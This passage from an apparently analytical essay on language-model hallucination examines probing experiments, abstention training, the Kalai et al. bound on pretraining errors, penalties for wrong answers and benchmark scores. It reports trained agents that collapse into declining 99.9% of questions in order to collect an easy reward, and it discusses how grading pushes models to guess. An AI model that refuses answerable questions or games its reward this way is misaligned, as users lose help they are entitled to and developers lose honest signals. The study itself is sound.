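Most of the experiments in the last two rows have a further limitation, because they give the model a statement that somebody else wrote. A model may represent "Paris is in Australia" as false without having any signal that distinguishes its own guesses from its knowledge.

Researchers could test directly for a shared cause by taking one open model and collecting its natural errors of each type, using the definitions and knowledge checks described earlier. Each type should include several question sets of similar length and difficulty, with right answers in the same format for comparison. At every layer, they would train probes on three types and test them on the fourth. Precision is much less of a problem than in comparisons across models, because a researcher can collect 200 wrong and 200 right answers in an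 afternoon. With that many, an AUC of .55 has a 95% interval of roughly .49 to .61.

The researchers would next steer the model along the direction found for each failure, and along random directions as a control, then count right answers, wrong answers and refusals for all four failures. If the direction found for invented citations also changed how often the model guessed birthdays, but not how often it repeated the knuckle myth, that would be good evidence for at least two causes. If every failure fell simply because the model refused more questions overall, the researchers would have found a direction that changes how cautious the model is.

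## Testing whether one fix works for all, and what a combined score costs

Experiments that change a model can give stronger evidence of a common cause than correlations, which can't establish one. In the formula *y*ᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, a remedy that lowers the hidden property η by Δ should lower each failure's score *y*ᵢ by λᵢΔ. If training a model to stop guessing birthdays also makes it invent fewer court cases and repeat fewer myths, the failures probably share a cause.

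A remedy that reduces only one failure is weaker evidence against a common cause (η), because it may have acted on that failure directly, just as an ice pack on a thermometer lowers the reading without curing the fever. Several remedies that each reduced a different failure would be stronger evidence.

An improvement in every failure can also mislead. Suppose a remedy makes a model withdraw a random share *d* of its answers. If *r* and *w* were the shares of right and wrong answers beforehand, the share of attempts that are wrong afterwards is

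(1 − *d*)*w* / ((1 − *d*)*w* + (1 − *d*)*r*) = *w* / (*w* + *r*)

which is what it was before. If *d* is one half, then false birthdays, invented cases and repeated myths all halve, but so do right answers. The model has become no better at recognising its own errors. An experimenter therefore has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals for every failure, before and after.

### What each remedy should reach

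*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in simulated settings such as grids and chess games, starts from the premise that different failures need different remedies. Misreading a fact and trusting misinformation are two of its examples. The definitions of the four failures lead to similar predictions:

| Remedy | Should reduce | Should do little for |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (supplying documents, usually from a search) | Ignorance and invented sources | Misreading a source |
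| Training to abstain | Ignorance and fabrication | Myths the model is sure of |
| Rewarding factual accuracy in training | Any error the grader recognises | Errors the grader shares |
| Correcting the training text | Imitative misconceptions | Facts missing from the text |

The evidence for retrieval is the most useful because Fan and colleagues measured both bad references and unsupported content. Web search reduced both failures. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking had nearly the same rate of bad references but very different rates of unsupported content. Finding a real paper and reporting it accurately therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

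Retrieval has drawbacks too. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, cites research showing that models with retrieval also refuse questions they could have answered. Retrieval also can't help a model count the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can train a model to abstain by showing it examples of good refusals, or by using reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested several versions of this training on agents that search for answers, and averaged the results over three benchmarks.

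| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Examples only, with varying shares of refusals | Declined about 10–13% of questions |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch, with refusal or unanswerable examples added | Declined 52.2% |
| The same, after initial training on examples | Kept answering unanswerable questions |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch, with a reward of 0.05 for declining | Declined 99.9% |

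The last row is surprising because a sensible test-taker would rarely decline for a reward of 0.05. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, declining is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%. But an untrained agent seldom finds the right answer, so the reward for declining is probably the easiest for it to discover.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses a related collapse that can occur when training penalises errors. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce the better ones. Once a model declines every time, all its attempts score the same, so the comparison provides no signal that would push it to start answering again.

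An agent that declines 99.9% of questions would score very well on ignorance, fabrication and myths alike. Someone who looked only at those scores might conclude that the developers had found the common cause of hallucination. The results don't show that abstention training must fail, because *To Answer or to Abstain* uses these methods as baselines for its own method, and its researchers may have tuned the baselines less carefully.

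### Rewarding accuracy and correcting the text

*KARL* (2026), which proposes another training method, describes a similar trade-off among earlier ones. Some adjust the accuracy reward, for example by penalising confident errors or claims outside the model's knowledge. According to *KARL*, hallucinations often persist under these methods because the model has no explicit option to decline to answer. Methods that provide this option reduce hallucinations further, but the models then refuse too often and give fewer correct answers. Neither comparison separates the four failures.

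There is some evidence that training reduces myths more than guesses. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The best models now avoid most of TruthfulQA's myths, yet when asked for obscure facts they lack, some still guess more than half the time. If one property caused both failures, they should have declined together. The comparison is loose, though, because some models were trained on TruthfulQA's questions.

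There appears to be no published experiment that corrects a model's training text, retrains the model and measures several failures. The closest evidence is Amin's finding that, in two model families trained on carefully selected data, larger models didn't do worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones. For other failures there is only theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that removing every error from the training text and adding examples of abstention wouldn't resolve most hallucinations.

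### Why a model trained on true statements makes false ones

That claim comes from a two-part argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part explains how errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The second explains why later training fails to remove them.

Suppose the text contains no errors. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a sorting test in which half the statements come from the text and half are random members of *E*. Anyone can use a language model to sort them, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. If *s* is the share of statements sorted wrongly, the share of the model's own output that is false satisfies

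error rate ≥ 2*s* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ (delta) is the difference between the probability that the model and the text each give to the accepted statements. It is small in a well-calibrated model. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each false statement that the sorter accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The share of false statements accepted therefore can't exceed the model's chance of producing one of them.
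2. The share of valid statements rejected is, to within δ, the model's chance of producing any rejected statement. Valid ones contribute at most |*V*|/|*E*| to that chance, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest must come from false statements.
3. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so the two shares add up to 2*s*. Together they can't exceed the model's error rate plus |*V*|/|*E*| and δ.

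A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model has no idea about the birthdays of 20% of people, it will sort about half the statements about them wrongly, so *s* is .10. The error rate is then at least .20 − 2/364 − δ, or about 19% if δ is zero.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such facts there are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so models rarely miss them.

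A model could avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would no longer match the text and δ would be large. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, and later training could in principle remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database and a calculator and declines everything else.

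### The penalty that makes honesty pay

Grading also encourages guessing, because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday at random gains 1/365 of a point on average, while a model that declines to answer gains nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

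Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and declining still scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, an error the 2026 paper corrects. Giving *t* points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

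Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise decline to answer. They also want this rule added to existing benchmarks, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

The 2026 paper tests this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a simple remedy, each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty from 0 to 9.

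Declining makes no sense at a penalty of 0, so the researchers changed the remedy and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The result shows that a second attempt helps, but not that the original remedy helps under ordinary grading.

### Which failures the argument covers

| Failure | Does the pretraining argument apply? | Does the grading argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, and birthdays are the main example | Yes |
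| Fabrication | Yes, if the model has to supply a title or name it never learned | Yes, if it could decline |
| Falsehood | Partly, if the model is bad at a task such as counting letters | Only if the model is unsure |
| Imitative misconception | Only in an informal remark, because the proof assumes error-free text | Only if the model doubts the myth |

Misconceptions are informally described as "garbage in, garbage out". A penalty for wrong answers won't stop a model from repeating a myth to which it assigns a high probability. If a model assigns 95% probability to the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, its expected score for answering is .95 − .05 × 9 = .5, even with a penalty of 9. The same applies to the high-certainty errors that Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found on facts the models had learned.

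The pretraining bound holds for both birthdays and letter counts, but that doesn't make them one property, because each has its own sorting error *s*. A developer could add a database of birthdays without improving letter counting, or train the model to spell words out without teaching it any birthdays. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells out DEEPSEEK and counts the Ds correctly. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the main thing ignorance and fabrication share is the model's tendency to guess, and myths mostly don't depend on it.

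### Objections to the argument

The collapse of the search agents suggests that a scoring rule can be right for a rational test-taker and still produce a useless model when developers train on it. Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests, not as a training reward. That distinction only partly answers the problem, because they also argue that developers effectively optimise for test scores throughout a model's development.

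Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently isn't enough for the rule to work. The model also needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be right. The four models in the 2026 experiment declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the remedy, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

It's also unclear how much leaderboards influence developers. AA-Omniscience already penalises wrong answers, and its results count towards Artificial Analysis's main index. On the current questions, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's newer model therefore guesses more readily than its predecessor, although it scored 5 points higher on the main index.

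Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, appeared on the same leaderboard. Two companies that face the same public scores produced very different models, so those scores can't be the only influence. Kalai and colleagues would probably answer that one penalty among many tests is the situation they complain about. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts twice as much as the hallucination rate in the main index.

### Choosing the wrong remedy

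A combined score can lead people to fix the wrong thing. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, few of the papers that called for outside knowledge or retraining had checked whether rewording the question would be enough, so some of the errors they studied may have needed only a better prompt.

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested how well models find the root causes of safety incidents. It counted "fabricated or inaccurate information" as hallucination and reported it in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for OpenAI's o3. A hospital could use those rates to choose Gemini for this task, but not to decide how to improve o3. Checking o3's claims against the incident reports would make sense if it misread them, but a reference book would help more if it lacked medical knowledge.

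Mixed definitions also make it harder to combine studies. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* found 21 relevant sources, only five of them empirical. The reviewers didn't pool the numbers, partly because definitions of hallucination varied across the sources. Differences in study design, setting and the models tested might have prevented pooling anyway.

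### Knowledge that looks like honesty

A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones can rise because a model has learned more, even if it still guesses just as often. With *k* for knowledge and *g* for readiness to guess, as before, the score is

*k* − (1 − *k*)*g*

If *g* stays the same, each extra point of knowledge adds 1 + *g* points to the score. A model that never guesses gains 1 point, while one that always guesses gains 2 because each new correct answer replaces a wrong one.

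Gemini 3 Pro led the Omniscience Index despite a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model scored 13 points, compared with 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. The article attributed the lead mainly to accuracy, and its headline added that hallucination rates remained high. A reader who took "reliability" to mean knowing when not to answer would have picked one of the models on the list most likely to guess.

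The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Gemini 4. Between Argon and Carbon, accuracy rose from 48% to 58% and the score rose from 46 to 54, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 4% to 11%. Wrong answers went from about 2.1% to 4.6% of all questions.

Carbon is probably the better model for most people, but its higher score doesn't mean it became more cautious. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) carried a headline that called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis had ranked it second, behind Argon.

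### A good model for the wrong job

A hallucination score from one task can also lead people to avoid a suitable model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented microbe species and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names and Grok 4 rejected 96%. On AA-Omniscience at launch, they had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, respectively. A biologist who wanted to screen out made-up species might have avoided both models because of those rates.

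The two tests differ in more than the type of failure they measure. Choosing "NA" from a list is easier than volunteering that you don't know, and a model can reject invented names by rejecting nearly every unusual name. GPT-5 nano, a small model, scored highest on the microbe test, at 99.5%. Before choosing it, the biologist should find out how many real species it also rejects.

### Choosing between two models

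The launch figures for AA-Omniscience make it possible to calculate when a buyer should prefer the cautious model. GPT-5 got 39% of all questions right and about 49.4% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and about 21.8% wrong. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *L*, and a refusal or partly correct answer count as 0. The average value per question is then

GPT-5: .39 − .494*L*

Haiku: .16 − .218*L*

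The two are equal when

*L* = (.39 − .16) / (.494 − .218) ≈ .83

GPT-5 is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 83% of the credit for a right one, and Haiku is better if the penalty is higher. The Omniscience Index makes the penalty equal to the credit, so it ranks Haiku higher.

But a buyer can also use neither model. At the point where the preference changes, both have a value of about −.02, so both do slightly more harm than good. GPT-5 stops being worth using when *L* passes .79, and Haiku when it passes .73. At every value of *L*, a buyer does better with GPT-5 or with neither model than with Haiku, because Haiku answers fewer questions and gets a slightly larger share of its attempts wrong.

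Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models such as Haiku may suit systems that pass unanswered questions to a search tool. The tool makes declining more valuable, but it also raises the value of sending it every question. If the tool works equally well on all the questions, Haiku is still never the best choice. These questions were deliberately hard, so the result doesn't apply to easier ones, where Haiku may get far more of its attempts right.

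The choice between newer models is more realistic. On the October questions, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. The table compares it with the two Gemini models and shows the value of each model's answers to 100 questions, counting one right answer as 1.

| Cost of an error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
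|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 | 46 | 53 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −130 | 16 | 29 |

Fable is best if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.6 times the credit for a right answer. Carbon is best from about 0.6 to about 4 times, and Argon is best above that, although rounding in the published figures means the switch from Carbon to Argon could fall anywhere from 3 to 5. Fable and Argon have the same published score, 46, but Fable is wrong about ten times as often, so the two are not equally suitable for brainstorming quiz questions or for checking drug doses.

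### The case for a single number

The best defence of a combined score is that buyers have to choose one model, which requires weighing each model's faults against one another. If nobody publishes a combined score, each buyer will make up a rough one. Such a score can also be useful without measuring a single property, as the Apgar score is for doctors even though it adds up separate signs.

Jackson and colleagues make roughly this case for the Omniscience Index, which they designed to reflect how useful a model would be in practice. They acknowledge that its penalty may be too harsh and suggest half a point as an alternative. Kalai and colleagues think that one fixed penalty can't suit every use but is arguably better than none.

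The defence works only if the index's makers publish the weights and the separate scores. Suppose model A invents 2 of every 100 citations and repeats 10 of every 100 myths, while model B invents 6 and repeats 2. With equal weights, A has 12 points of error and B has 8, so B looks better. A law firm might count an invented citation as five times as bad as a repeated myth, which gives A 20 points and B 32, but it couldn't calculate those scores from the original totals alone.

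Some weights make sense only for particular jobs. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. That rule is reasonable for a court filing but too strict for a first draft that a lawyer will check. The best model also varies by subject. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so Jackson and colleagues advise choosing a model based on its intended use.

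An index with published weights is useful for choosing which model to buy, but it gives little guidance on how to fix one. A higher total score is also not evidence that a model has become more honest.

### A template for reporting

A report on a model could give each failure its own row and publish every count. *AgentAbstain* measures unnecessary refusals together with cases where the model should have refused but didn't, and the last column applies the same idea to each failure.

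| Failure | Questions | Counts to publish | Where to count needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Facts the model has shown it knows | Right, wrong, declined | The same questions |
| Ignorance | Real facts it has never produced under many prompts | Right by luck, wrong, declined | Known facts of similar obscurity |
| Imitative misconception | New questions about popular myths | Right, myth repeated, other error, declined | Similar questions with no myth |
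| Fabrication | Requests for papers, court cases or software packages | Real and relevant, real but wrong, nonexistent, declined | Requests that real examples can satisfy |
| Unfaithfulness | Questions about a supplied document | Supported, unsupported, contradicted, declined | Questions the document answers |

Above the table, the report should state:

- the model's version and reasoning setting, and whether it could search
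- the exact instruction about declining
- the number of questions in each row, with a 95% interval for each rate
- who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader agreed with people
- any change to an earlier figure, with the reason

These details are often missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate and later restored the original 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the model's technical documentation barely described the test and didn't give the number of questions.

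If the report includes a combined score, it should give the formula and the results for at least two error penalties, such as 1 and 9. Readers with other priorities can then calculate the score using their own penalties.
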